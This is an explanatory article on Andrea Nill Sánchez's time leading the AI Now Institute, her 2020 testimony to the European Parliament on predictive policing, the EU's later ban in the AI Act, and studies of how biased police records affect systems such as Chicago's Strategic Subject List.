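# Andrea Nill Sánchez at the AI Now Institute, 2019–2021

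## Who is Andrea Nill Sánchez, and when did she lead the AI Now Institute?

Andrea Nill Sánchez is a New York lawyer and communications specialist who served as executive director of the AI Now Institute (AI Now), which studies the social effects of artificial intelligence (AI) and was then part of New York University (NYU). She took the post sometime between October 2019 and February 2020. In February 2020 she testified to the European Parliament on predictive policing, the use of algorithms to estimate where crime may occur or who may be an offender or victim. No announcement of her departure has been found, so the length of her tenure is unknown.

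### The AI Now Institute

AI Now grew out of a symposium that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy organized in 2016, under President Obama. Its leaders were Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Meredith Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group. The symposium covered the near-term effect of AI on inequality, labor, ethics and health care.

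Crawford and Whittaker launched the institute at NYU on 15 November 2017, with support from six of the university's schools, including engineering, law and business. They also partnered with the American Civil Liberties Union to help them understand which communities AI affected most. *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, from NYU's Tandon engineering school, described AI Now as the first institute of its kind and the first AI research institute founded and led by women.

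Crawford told National Public Radio that month that the two had started it because people were bringing AI into health care, education and criminal justice as though the difficulties were purely technical. She wanted sociologists, lawyers and historians to study them as social problems first. Engineers can look for better data or code when a system's errors are technical, but if the trouble lies in the agency that uses the system, a more accurate version may do the same damage more efficiently. Crawford made the point in *Nature* in 2019 with the line "These tools are dangerous when they fail and harmful when they work," which NYU Tandon's *AI Now symposium sends up a warning on harmful AI* (2019) repeated.

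Much of the institute's work concerned automated decision systems, software that makes or informs decisions about people, such as whom an agency investigates or who receives a benefit. The founders' standard example in 2019 was MiDAS, which the state of Michigan installed to flag workers suspected of benefits fraud. In the AI Now Institute's *The Growing Pushback Against Harmful AI* (2019), a published version of their opening talk at that year's symposium, Crawford and Whittaker recounted that Michigan dismissed its entire fraud detection division when it brought the system in. By their figures, MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time and falsely accused more than 40,000 residents. A lower count of over 20,000, from a 2016 newspaper report, was also in circulation. They described the system as part of a wider set of austerity policies, so they did not think fixing the software would have addressed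 the cause.

MiDAS is also an example of why algorithmic accountability matters, which means making those who build or use automated systems explain them, answer for their effects and correct harm. In Michigan, civil rights attorney Jennifer Lord pursued this by suing on behalf of the people accused and taking the case to the state's supreme court. Such a lawsuit comes after the damage, and AI Now also wanted agencies to face scrutiny before they switched a system on.

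### Her career before AI Now

Before AI Now, Nill Sánchez worked in press relations and litigation. She was born in Guatemala, grew up in New York State, and earned a bachelor's degree at Cornell University. She began her career at the United Food and Commercial Workers International Union as a Spanish-language spokesperson and bilingual communications specialist. *Andrea Nill Sánchez*, a profile on the website of her later employer, Raben, gives the fullest outline of her career after that. Truthout's older author page, *Andrea Nill Sanchez*, adds some details about the early years. She worked in communications at the Immigration Policy Center, where she founded the blog Immigration Impact, and then joined ThinkProgress, the news site of the Center for American Progress Action Fund, as an immigration researcher and blogger.

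She earned her law degree at Yale, clerked for Judge Edgardo Ramos in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, and worked as a trial attorney at Keker, Van Nest & Peters, a litigation firm. Her clients there included a Guatemalan asylum applicant with three children, a prisoner who sought to reform California's parole system, and a technology company opposing a Fortune 500 corporation. That last case is the only item on the profile from before AI Now that has any connection to the technology industry.

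Some of her public appointments were closer to the institute's concerns. She was a member of the San Francisco Human Rights Commission and of the San Francisco Bar Association's Criminal Justice Task Force, and she co-chaired a subcommittee on bias. Raben gives no dates for any of this. She probably held the San Francisco posts while working at Keker, a firm based in that city, but the profile alone doesn't confirm it.

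AI Now's founders, who both came from research posts at technology companies, chose an executive director with experience in law and journalism. Immigration was the subject she had worked on longest. Neither profile of her lists any research on computing.

### How the leaders divided the work

Crawford and Whittaker kept their leadership roles after she arrived. They appeared as co-founders and co-directors at the institute's fourth annual symposium on 2 October 2019, where they opened the evening with a review of the year and closed it with a call to keep challenging harmful uses of AI. Each also took part in one of the later sessions. Nill Sánchez chaired the first panel, "AI and the Police State".

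The panel suited her background. According to the Pratt Institute School of Information's *Event Review* (2019), written by a student who covered the symposium, Marisa Franco of the advocacy group Mijente spoke about how US immigration authorities rely on local police and on contracts with technology companies. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor of African American studies, criticized the algorithms that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was the third speaker. The review doesn't report anything Nill Sánchez said as chair, so the event is evidence of her role and the subjects she took on, but not of her own opinions.

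In American nonprofits, an executive director usually manages the staff and budget and represents the organization to outsiders. No published job description shows whether AI Now divided responsibilities the same way, and its arrangement was less common because it already had two co-directors. Raben's summary of her time there credits her with "narrative change", meaning a shift in how people talked about the effects of AI, especially on communities of color. The summary describes the job as a communications professional would, on a page meant to attract clients, and doesn't mention management. It is consistent with her two dated public appearances, the panel and the hearing in the European Parliament.

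Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who had come from the New York Civil Liberties Union in April 2018, was the institute's Director of Policy Research. She designed and coordinated its work on law, policy and civil rights, according to *Rashida Richardson*, a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. According to her own CV, she also headed the research teams and led a "policy advocacy strategy". On that account, advocacy was partly her job too, and her work was not clearly separate from the executive director's. Richardson led the institute's study of police data, which the founders drew on in their symposium talk and which matters a good deal for the testimony Nill Sánchez gave four months later.

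Amba Kak, who had been a policy adviser at Mozilla, joined in 2019 and handled policy outside the United States. Her title varied between Director of Global Policy and Director of Global Programs. When the European Commission asked for comments on its plans for AI regulation, Kak, Richardson and Dobbe (2020) responded for the institute in *Submission to the European Commission on "White Paper on AI"*. Roel Dobbe was a postdoctoral researcher there. Nill Sánchez was not a named author of the June submission, although she had addressed the European Parliament on a related subject in February. The policy staff may have written the institute's formal legal positions while the executive director presented its work in public. However, this interpretation rests on only two documents, and she may have contributed to the submission without signing it.

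The institute's main publication of the period, *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019), does not help to distinguish the roles. It lists sixteen authors, including Nill Sánchez, in nearly alphabetical order, so her place in the list does not show which passages she wrote, if any.

### When she held the post

The best evidence for when she started comes from the Pratt reviewer, who called her the "incoming Executive Director" at the October 2019 symposium. This suggests she had accepted the position by 2 October 2019 but, if the title was exact, had not yet begun. The December 2019 report places her at the institute by the end of that year, but the citation gives no job titles.

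The first firm date for her in office is 20 February 2020, when The Next Web's *Predictive policing systems are flawed because they replicate and amplify racism* (2020), a news story on the hearing in the European Parliament, identified her as AI Now's executive director. The institute's own notice, *On the risks and harms of predictive policing* (2020), posted on 21 February, called her simply "AI Now's Andrea Nill Sánchez". Justicia's *AI Now's testimony to the European Parliament on predictive policing* (2020), a short web notice also dated 21 February, is the latest dated page found that uses her full title.

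There is no later record of her time at AI Now. Neither the institute's notices nor her profile at Raben includes an end date or a reason for her leaving, and no other evidence suggests either. She may have stayed for some months after the hearing or for much longer.

### The other departures

Several of her colleagues left within two years of the hearing, and their dates are easier to establish. Richardson left AI Now in October 2020, according to her CV. She had started a visiting post at Rutgers Law School and a fellowship at the German Marshall Fund that August. She moved to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in July 2021.

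The largest change came on 19 November 2021, when Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law, appointed three people from AI Now as advisers. Whittaker became Senior Advisor on Artificial Intelligence to the Chair. Kak and Sarah Myers West, a research scholar at the institute who studied labor and accountability in the technology industry, became senior advisers on AI. The FTC announcement assigned all three to an informal AI Strategy Group, to work with the agency's technologists and Olivier Sylvain, a law professor from Fordham University. Richardson joined the FTC in February 2022 as an attorney advisor to Khan. She, Whittaker, Kak and West had all co-written the 2019 report.

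Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) said the FTC appointments probably signaled more regulatory attention to technologies such as facial recognition. The Daily Wire, a right-of-center outlet, later criticized them, arguing that groups with funding from the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, including AI Now, had used their influence to place staff in the Biden administration's regulatory bodies. InfluenceWatch's *AI Now Institute*, a profile by a partisan watchdog, relays that argument. Nill Sánchez was not one of the appointees, but her absence from the FTC announcement is no evidence that she had already left AI Now, since the agency was introducing only its own new staff.

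Crawford's departure is nearly as hard to date as Nill Sánchez's. Crawford was the first-named author of the December 2019 report. The institute had two co-directors at that time, but in November 2021 the FTC described Whittaker as its "Faculty Director", which may reflect a change in Crawford's position. InfluenceWatch, citing Crawford's own website, listed her as no longer actively affiliated by June 2024. She left sometime between December 2019 and June 2024, and no source found narrows the date further or gives her reasons.

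### Who ran the institute next

Kak and Myers West returned from the FTC to lead AI Now, which had become independent of NYU in mid-2022. InfluenceWatch dates Kak's executive directorship to September 2022. Its profile needs some care because it puts the institute's founding in 2007, ten years too early, and lists Myers West as co-executive director from August 2018, although the FTC still described her as a research scholar in 2021. Its date for Kak, however, matches other accounts that place her promotion in 2022. Myers West was first managing director, the title given on *Sarah Myers West*, a speaker page from the privacy professionals' association IAPP that dates from shortly after her FTC term. The AI Now Institute now lists the two as co-executive directors and Whittaker as chief advisor. Crawford is not on the staff list.

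It is unclear whether Nill Sánchez handed over directly to anyone, or who managed the institute day to day between the FTC appointments and September 2022.

Her next known post was communications and public affairs director at Columbia University's Justice Lab, where she worked to get the center's research into newspapers such as *The New York Times* and *USA Today*. She then moved to Raben, where she is a principal in the strategic communications practice and regional lead in New York. The fields she covers for the firm's clients include technology policy, criminal justice, immigration and labor rights.

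## What did she tell the European Parliament about predictive policing, and what did it do next?

Nill Sánchez told the European Parliament that predictive policing systems would "never be safe" unless the criminal justice system behind them was reformed. In October 2021 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against using AI to predict who will commit crimes. A narrower ban later became EU law and has applied since February 2025. It does not cover predictions about where crime will happen, and research published in June 2025 described police in several European countries still using predictive systems.

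### The hearing

The Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) held the hearing on the afternoon of 20 February 2020. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, had published its white paper on AI the day before, and members expected it to propose a law next. According to the Parliament's press notice, *MEPs to look into Artificial Intelligence in criminal law on Thursday*, the hearing was meant to examine the benefits and risks of AI in criminal law, including predictive policing and facial recognition. The speakers came from the Council of Europe, a United Nations crime research institute, the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and data protection supervisor, universities, think tanks and civil society groups.

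The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, published its speaker's text as *LIBE Public Hearing "Artificial Intelligence in Criminal Law"* (2020). The speaker saw real uses for AI in police work. It could search old unsolved cases for clues investigators had missed, and it had already made it much easier to trace images of child abuse. The police also needed better ways to identify criminals, who were automating cyberattacks and could use faked videos for blackmail.

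Facial recognition worried the speaker more because it makes errors and works without physical contact, possibly without the person's knowledge. The speaker was also more worried about software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, such as COMPAS in the United States and HART in Britain. These programs attribute a group's statistical characteristics to one person, which fits poorly with the principle that a sentence should suit the individual. The speaker called for a binding international convention.

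According to Wahl's *EP LIBE* (2020), a short report for the criminal law journal eucrim, other panelists expected AI to play a growing part in fighting terrorist financing. They also warned that poor data and biased algorithms could cause discrimination against ethnic groups when police use facial recognition. EPIC's *EU Hearing on AI in Criminal Justice Highlights Concerns* (2020), a same-day note from an American privacy group, listed transparency, explainability and accountability as common themes.

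The Council of Europe's speaker brought up PredPol, an American predictive policing program that critics had faulted, after almost ten years of use, for giving officers no new information. That would make the software a waste of money. Nill Sánchez's objection was more serious. She thought software that repeats what the police already believe does harm.

### Her argument

The AI Now Institute put her full testimony online. The Next Web quoted parts of it the day she gave it, and the technology policy blog Techdirt quoted longer passages in *EU Parliament Told Predictive Policing Software Relies On Dirty Data*. The two articles quote most of her argument but only paraphrase two of its steps.

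She described predictive policing as "fallible systems" that are "neither magic nor a precise science". Her definition covered forecasts about places and about people, whether as offenders or victims. The distinction between places and people mattered a great deal when the EU later wrote its law.

The forecasts rely mainly on police records, which she called "inherently subjective". She said these reflect "police practices and policies—not actual crime rates", because officers have wide discretion over what they pursue and overlook. If people in two neighborhoods use drugs at the same rate but the police patrol only one of them, the records will show a drug problem there, and software that learns from them will recommend more patrols in the same neighborhood.

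Some records are worse than selective because they come from unlawful or discriminatory stops and arrests. AI Now called police data shaped by such practices "dirty data". Nill Sánchez cited a study of 13 US police jurisdictions, which she credited to her colleagues, and used Chicago as an example. She warned that predictive policing could spread and amplify "corrupt, illegal, and unethical conduct" in police forces around the world.

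The Next Web reported that she thought no current technical method could solve the problem of biased data. Techdirt wrote that there was no way to cleanse the systems of dirty data. Neither quoted her on this, and only The Next Web's version leaves room for a future technical solution. She probably reasoned that correcting the data would require knowing how much crime really took place and which arrests were wrongful, neither of which can be determined from police records.

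The other part of her argument that is known only from paraphrase concerns secrecy. Techdirt wrote that outsiders can't inspect most of these systems and have to judge them by their results, which police release or withhold as they please. People the software flags therefore have little chance of challenging the data behind it.

She concluded that a police department couldn't solve the problem by buying better software, because the fault lay in how the police behave and the software only learns from that behavior. In her view, the systems would become safe only after the criminal justice system was reformed.

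She told the committee that this applied to Europe too. American criminal justice was "a vestige of slavery", she said, but discriminatory policing was "endemic across the globe, including in Europe". This part of her case had the least evidence. Her colleagues had studied only American police forces, and neither news report quotes her giving a European example. To extend the argument to Europe, she needed to show that European police records had similar faults and that police there were feeding them into predictive systems.

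No other public statement by her on AI has turned up, including on long-term or catastrophic risk, though she may have made some.

### The impact assessment she proposed

Nill Sánchez also proposed that, "as a first step", any agency considering predictive policing tools should carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a review of a system's likely effects before the agency uses it. The idea came from a framework AI Now had published in 2018, before she joined.

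Her version had four parts:

- The agency assesses the system's potential effects on fairness, justice and bias.
- People outside the agency carry out a "meaningful" review.
- The agency notifies the public and invites comments.
- People whom the system affects get stronger due process rights, meaning formal ways to challenge unfair, biased or otherwise harmful results.

The first part is the weakest by her own argument, because it relies on the police to find fault with their own records. Techdirt similarly wrote that police departments don't recognize how their biases affect the data. The outside review and public comments are meant to catch what the agency misses. They also address the complaint about secrecy, since an agency has to disclose something about a system to get useful comments on it.

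The proposal is harder to reconcile with her claim that the systems can't yet be safe. An impact assessment normally helps an agency decide whether to go ahead with a system. If every predictive policing system depends on an unreformed justice system, every honest assessment should lead the agency to decide against it, and a ban would be simpler.

The two positions are compatible if she saw the assessment as a way to stop agencies from adopting these systems without scrutiny during the slower work of reform. Her phrase "as a first step" supports that reading, as does Techdirt's report that she also called for reform of the whole criminal justice system. An assessment could also persuade a police department that would never accept her general argument, by showing it the faults in its own data. In the quoted passages, she does not say what should happen when a system fails its assessment. Unless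 failure means the agency must abandon the system, a police force could complete all four parts and use it anyway. She also does not call for a ban in these passages, so the Parliament soon went further than she had on this point.

### The 2021 resolution

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* on 6 October 2021. The vote was 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary. A resolution of this kind states the Parliament's position and is not legally binding.

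The text lists the February 2020 hearing among its background material, along with the Commission's white paper, a LIBE Committee trip to the United States that month and the opinions of two other committees. It doesn't name Nill Sánchez or AI Now, but several passages are close to what she had said. Members wrote that the data used to train predictive policing algorithms "reflects ongoing surveillance priorities" and may therefore reproduce and amplify existing biases. They added that records of racist policing would "inevitably" produce racist results. Similar arguments were common among researchers and campaigners by then, so the resemblance is weak evidence that her testimony influenced the text.

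To address secrecy, members also wanted police and courts to buy only systems that independent auditors could examine, and they asked for regular audits with the results in public registers. Nill Sánchez had said that agencies "should" carry out impact assessments. The Parliament went further by calling for a compulsory assessment of effects on fundamental rights before any police force or court used an AI system. It wanted civil society groups to take part and the results to be public as far as possible.

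The Parliament opposed police use of AI to predict the behavior of individuals or groups from historical data, past behavior, group membership, location or similar characteristics. The passage is about attempts to identify likely offenders and treats location as a type of data about people, so it doesn't clearly cover software that only marks areas on a map.

Members' stated reasons for this position came largely from the American trip. Police departments in New York City and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had said they phased out their predictive programs because of poor effectiveness, discriminatory impact and practical failure. This testimony was useful because police forces have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own programs. In the resolution, members also said that the two cities' move to community policing had reduced crime, but they gave no figures and didn't rule out other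 causes. In the same paragraph, they criticized predictive software for finding correlations but being unable to establish causes.

In the resolution, members acknowledged possible benefits of police use of AI in work on financial crime, terrorist financing and the sexual exploitation of children, much as the speakers at the hearing had.

### The ban in the AI Act

Part of the Parliament's position became binding in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban on crime prediction went into the bill as an amendment after a long campaign. More than 50 groups supported it, including Amnesty Tech, Human Rights Watch and European Digital Rights, according to *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law*, a statement by the criminal justice organization Fair Trials. Fair Trials also supported an earlier version from the Parliament's lead committees, which covered predictions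 about individuals but not about areas. So many people worked for the ban that it can't be credited to one witness at a 2020 hearing.

The law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces the current text of the AI Act in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 5(1)(d) prohibits anyone from marketing, putting into service or using an AI system to "assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling that person or on their "personality traits and characteristics". Profiling here means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The article exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

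The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by a privacy think tank, the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 require any other element in the assessment to be real, substantial and meaningful. This is meant to stop police from avoiding the ban by adding a token factor. But the guidelines are non-binding, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator.

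Under the guidelines, police may still use software to forecast crime in particular parts of a city, as long as it doesn't profile individuals. The ban also doesn't cover predictions of administrative offenses or most risk assessments of companies. Systems used exclusively for national security fall outside the AI Act altogether.

Systems that support a human assessment count as "high-risk", a category with its own requirements, such as human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum describes every system that falls just outside the ban as high-risk. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, applies the term only to systems that support a human assessment, so it is less certain that the requirements apply to place-based forecasting.

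The ban and Nill Sánchez's testimony differ because they rest on different reasoning. The ban is based on the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people by what they have done and not by what a computer predicts they will do. A forecast about a street corner is not a judgment of any particular person, so it does not conflict with that principle. Nill Sánchez objected to the data. If police records exaggerate crime in a neighborhood, police who use a map built from them will send more officers there, whether or not the software names anyone.

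The exception for human assessment raises a similar problem. She argued that many arrests in the records should never have happened, yet a past arrest may look like an "objective and verifiable" fact. The guidelines don't directly define that phrase, but they give examples, such as a person's suspicious and dangerous behavior in a crowd. That example suggests that the Commission meant present conduct. Regulators and courts still have to settle how much weight police may give to old records.

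### Use and enforcement since the ban

The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025. Less than five months later, Statewatch, a civil liberties organization in London, published *Police racism and criminalisation across Europe increasingly fuelled by digital 'prediction'* (2025), on research by partner organizations in Belgium, France, Germany and Spain. They found police and criminal justice authorities using data-based systems to predict where crime would occur and to profile people as likely criminals. Statewatch linked these systems to identity checks, searches, home raids and arrests, and to sentencing and probation decisions. It reported that they disproportionately affected racialized communities, migrants, poorer areas and people with mental health problems.

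These findings supply some of the European evidence that Nill Sánchez's testimony lacked. Statewatch made much the same argument as she did, that historical police records carry the biases of the institutions that produced them, and it described similar secrecy. But it was campaigning for a complete ban, and its partners included groups that oppose police surveillance, so their choice of cases may not represent European policing overall.

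Continued use of predictive policing doesn't show that police were breaking the law. The ban doesn't cover systems that focus on locations, which Statewatch's full report, *New technology, old injustice* (2025), discusses separately from systems that focus on people. Some of the research probably describes practice from before February 2025. Civil society groups nonetheless argue that predictive policing tools violate the AI Act, as Wahl (2025) noted in eucrim's report on the findings.

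The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OxRec about 44,000 times a year to estimate whether offenders would reoffend. An investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Ministry of Justice and Security told the service to adjust the algorithm or stop using it. OxRec assessed people already in the justice system, so the case is weak evidence about police forecasts of new crimes, but it does show that old data caused problems outside the United States too.

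Authorities have been able to enforce the AI Act's prohibitions since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series reported that no regulator had announced any action under them, including on crime prediction.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which left the ban on crime prediction in place. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and raised the number of prohibited practices from eight to ten. The two new prohibitions cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Both were due to take effect on 2 December 2026.

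The delay to the obligations for many high-risk systems matters more for predictive policing. They were due on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The delay covers police software that escapes the ban because it supports a human assessment. Until then, the main legal limits on this software are older rules, including the EU's data protection rules for law enforcement, which prohibit profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive personal data.

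## How strong is the evidence that biased police data distorts predictions?

There is good evidence that biased police records can distort predictions, but much less evidence of how far they have done so in systems that police used. The study behind Nill Sánchez's testimony identified nine US jurisdictions where tainted records were available to predictive systems, but it did not test any predictions. In Chicago, arrest records went directly into a system that scored almost 400,000 people. A randomized trial in Los Angeles found no sign that an algorithm changed the ethnic mix of arrests, but the trial compared the algorithm only with the police's own analysts.

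### The "Dirty Data" study

Three of her AI Now colleagues, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, wrote the study, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019). They looked for places where the police had developed or used a predictive system around the same time as an official investigation, court order or settlement over corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. They found 13, including New York, Chicago and Ferguson, Missouri.

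They looked for evidence of misconduct in Justice Department reports, court filings and consent decrees, which are court-enforced agreements to reform. Their evidence about the software came from vendors' marketing and websites, published studies, press reports and local government records. They then checked whether police data from the period of misconduct was available to train or run the software.

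"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" found that police data from periods of illegal or biased practices was available to predictive policing systems in nine jurisdictions. The evidence from the other four was inconclusive. The paper says this overlap presented "at least some risk" that the systems would reproduce those practices, and it uses stronger phrases, such as "extremely high risk", only for particular places. None of these phrases refers to a calculated probability. The count of nine is also slightly inconsistent, because the main text includes Maricopa County, while the appendix lists the evidence there as unclear, along with that from Baltimore, Ferguson and Milwaukee.

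Some of the misconduct was more relevant to crime data than the rest. Unlawful stops and arrests go straight into police records. Miami's agreement with the Justice Department concerned excessive force with firearms, which wouldn't obviously change the record of where burglaries happen. The authors chose only departments with documented misconduct, so nine out of 13 is not an estimate for American police in general.

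"Dirty Data, Bad Predictions" describes three cases in detail. Chicago is the strongest, because its system used arrest data from years when, federal investigators found, police used force in unconstitutional and racially biased ways.

The Justice Department reported in 2011 that New Orleans police had made unlawful stops and arrests. It also found a racial disparity in youth arrests too large for differences in offending to explain fully. The next year the city began using software from the data-mining company Palantir. The software drew on police reports, calls for service and records of street encounters, and Richardson and colleagues found no indication that anyone had corrected this data before the software used it. City documents described the people the system identified as mostly young Black men, the group that police had targeted. Richardson and colleagues thought the biased data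 partly explained this but accepted that there could be other reasons.

The evidence was weakest for Maricopa County, Arizona. A federal court found in 2013 that the sheriff's office had unconstitutionally stopped and detained Latino drivers, but the authors found no evidence that the office ran a predictive system. Four cities in the county had used or tested one. Mesa, a PredPol customer, also used a regional database containing the sheriff's records, but the authors couldn't confirm that any of those records reached PredPol.

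The authors inferred the risk of distortion from documents in all three cases. To measure the distortion, they would have had to compare a system's forecasts with an independent estimate of crime, or run the system again without the tainted records. Police departments and vendors disclosed too little for that. The study is therefore good evidence that predictive systems were exposed to bad data, but it can't show how much that data changed their predictions.

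### How a skewed record sustains itself

An example shows why a bias in the records might persist. Suppose two districts each have 100 offenses a week. The police send 60 patrols to the first and 40 to the second, and each patrol records one offense. The records then show 60 offenses in the first district and 40 in the second, although both had 100.

If software divides the next week's patrols in proportion to the records, it sends 60 and 40 again, and the imbalance never corrects itself. If the police instead move ten more patrols each week to the district with the higher count, the split becomes 70 to 30 and then 80 to 20, and each new set of records appears to justify the last move.

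The error in this example is easy to find, because both districts produce one recorded offense per patrol. A department that knew where its officers had patrolled could correct for it, but the data would still include the unlawful arrests that Nill Sánchez warned about.

Researchers have found the same effect in more realistic models. Kristian Lum, one of the 2019 panelists, and William Isaac simulated predictive policing with drug crime records from Oakland, California. The simulated police kept returning to minority and low-income neighborhoods, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026).

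However, biased policing can raise or lower predicted risk, depending partly on what the software is built to predict. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) used synthetic data modeled on New York's stop-and-frisk searches. When a model learned to predict whom the police would search, more bias against Black people raised their predicted risk. When it learned only from the results of searches, more bias lowered their predicted risk, probably because biased officers search Black people on weaker grounds, so a smaller share of those searches finds anything.

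### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago police used the Strategic Subject List to score people by their estimated risk of involvement in a shooting, as victim or offender. The Illinois Institute of Technology built the model, and the police began a pilot in 2013.

The first version used arrest records to count a person's arrests alongside people who later became homicide victims. It also counted links one step further away, through a shared acquaintance. It covered five years and gave recent arrests more weight. Police staff reviewed the results and put 426 people on the list.

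Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated this version for RAND, a nonprofit research organization, in *Predictions put into practice*. They compared people on the list with similar people who were not, and found that being on the list made no significant difference to their chances of being shot or killed over the next year. Only three of the city's 405 homicide victims in that period were on the list. Homicides were falling, but the decline had begun before the pilot.

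People on the list were 50% more likely to have a recorded street contact with the police. After statistical adjustment, they were also 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this figure is based on nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects.

The evaluation tested the program's results, not the model's validity, so it is weak evidence about dirty data. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names, which could explain the lack of results even if the predictions were good. The model had some predictive value. About 0.7% of the people on the list were killed within the year, compared with 0.4% of other people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim.

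Later versions relied on arrests more directly. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that the police scored everyone they had arrested at least once in the previous four years, whether or not the person had a history of violence. The fifth version considered:

- age at the latest arrest, with higher scores for younger people
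- arrests for violence, illegal weapons and drugs
- gang affiliation
- the recent trend in the person's involvement in crime
- how often the person had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault

The inspector general issued the advisory on 23 January 2020, four weeks before Nill Sánchez testified. The inspector general found the scores unreliable, partly because the police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records lacked the person's age at their latest arrest, and others listed criminal activity after the person's death, though these errors affected only a small percentage of people.

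The finding most relevant to AI Now's argument was that the model counted everyone arrested as having committed the crime, even if prosecutors dropped the case or a court acquitted them. The inspector general concluded that separating arrests from convictions would have lowered or eliminated these people's scores. This is the most direct evidence that doubtful police records changed the output of a system in use, but the advisory doesn't give the number of people affected. Someone who received a police warning because of their score could face harsher charges after a later arrest.

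The police ended the program on 1 November 2019, but the advisory does not attribute this to bias. The federal grant had expired a month earlier, and the department had made no plan to continue without it. As of August, the department had not received the algorithm from the institute.

The inspector general also contradicts one of the study's claims. Richardson and colleagues, citing outside analyses of published data, wrote that more than a third of the people on the list had never been arrested or been a victim of crime. According to the inspector general, nobody received a score without an arrest. That account is more reliable, since the office examined internal police data and interviewed a researcher who had worked on the model. The published data may have shown only certain types of arrest, which would explain the discrepancy, but neither source confirms this. The correction does not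 undermine the study's main argument. The demographic makeup of the people with scores matched that of arrests in Chicago, so any bias in whom the police arrested also affected who got a score.

### The vendors' reply

Companies that sold place-based systems answered this criticism by saying they didn't use arrests. PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of crimes, mainly from victims' reports, and that it excluded drug offenses and traffic citations to avoid officer bias. The makers of HunchLab, a competing product, said they tended to rely on the public's calls for service when predicting minor "quality of life" crimes.

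This solves part of the problem. In the two-district example, suppose victims in each district report 40 of the 100 offenses and the software uses only their reports. It then divides the patrols equally, whatever the earlier split was. But if people in the second district distrust the police and report only 20 offenses, the first district gets twice as many patrols. The second then has too little protection, which is a different harm from the excessive policing Nill Sánchez described.

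Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues in which two different models predicted fewer crime hot spots in districts where victims reported less, regardless of the true crime rate.

Richardson and colleagues also objected that callers have biases of their own. White residents, for example, sometimes call the police about Black people who are doing nothing illegal. Another objection was that officers decide whether a reported incident counts as a crime and how serious it was. The Los Angeles police, for example, wrongly recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence showing whether PredPol, which later worked with the department, had used those records.

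Statistical correction is possible in principle. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) tries to adjust predictions for the reporting rate, the share of actual offenses that end up in the police database. The actual number of offenses is still unknown. The paper also combines victims' failure to report with officers' failure to record, because data separating the two is almost impossible to get from local police, so its method can't isolate the error that comes from the police.

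### The Los Angeles trial

The best experimental evidence supporting the vendors comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target areas, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. An algorithm chose the areas on randomly selected days and a police analyst chose them on the others, and the officers did not know which. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars.

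Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the target areas with arrests on the other days. They found no significant difference in the proportions of arrestees who were Black, Latino or white, either across the police divisions or inside the target areas. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. But the algorithm had chosen areas with more crime, and arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

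The trial is good evidence against one fear, that officers would arrest a larger share of minority residents once an algorithm directed their patrols. As the authors acknowledged, it doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with. If the analysts' maps and the algorithm's maps had the same bias, the comparison would show no difference. The authors also had no data on stops and searches that didn't lead to arrest, and they warned that the result might not hold for systems that used arrests or personal information. Semsar and colleagues add that the trial didn't examine how patrols might become concentrated over a longer period.

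Mohler was the lead author of the 2015 paper that first reported the trial's effect on crime. Several of its authors had a financial stake in PredPol, according to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a research review by the R Street Institute, a think tank. This conflict of interest is a reason to want independent replication, though the random assignment of maps makes the comparison harder to manipulate.

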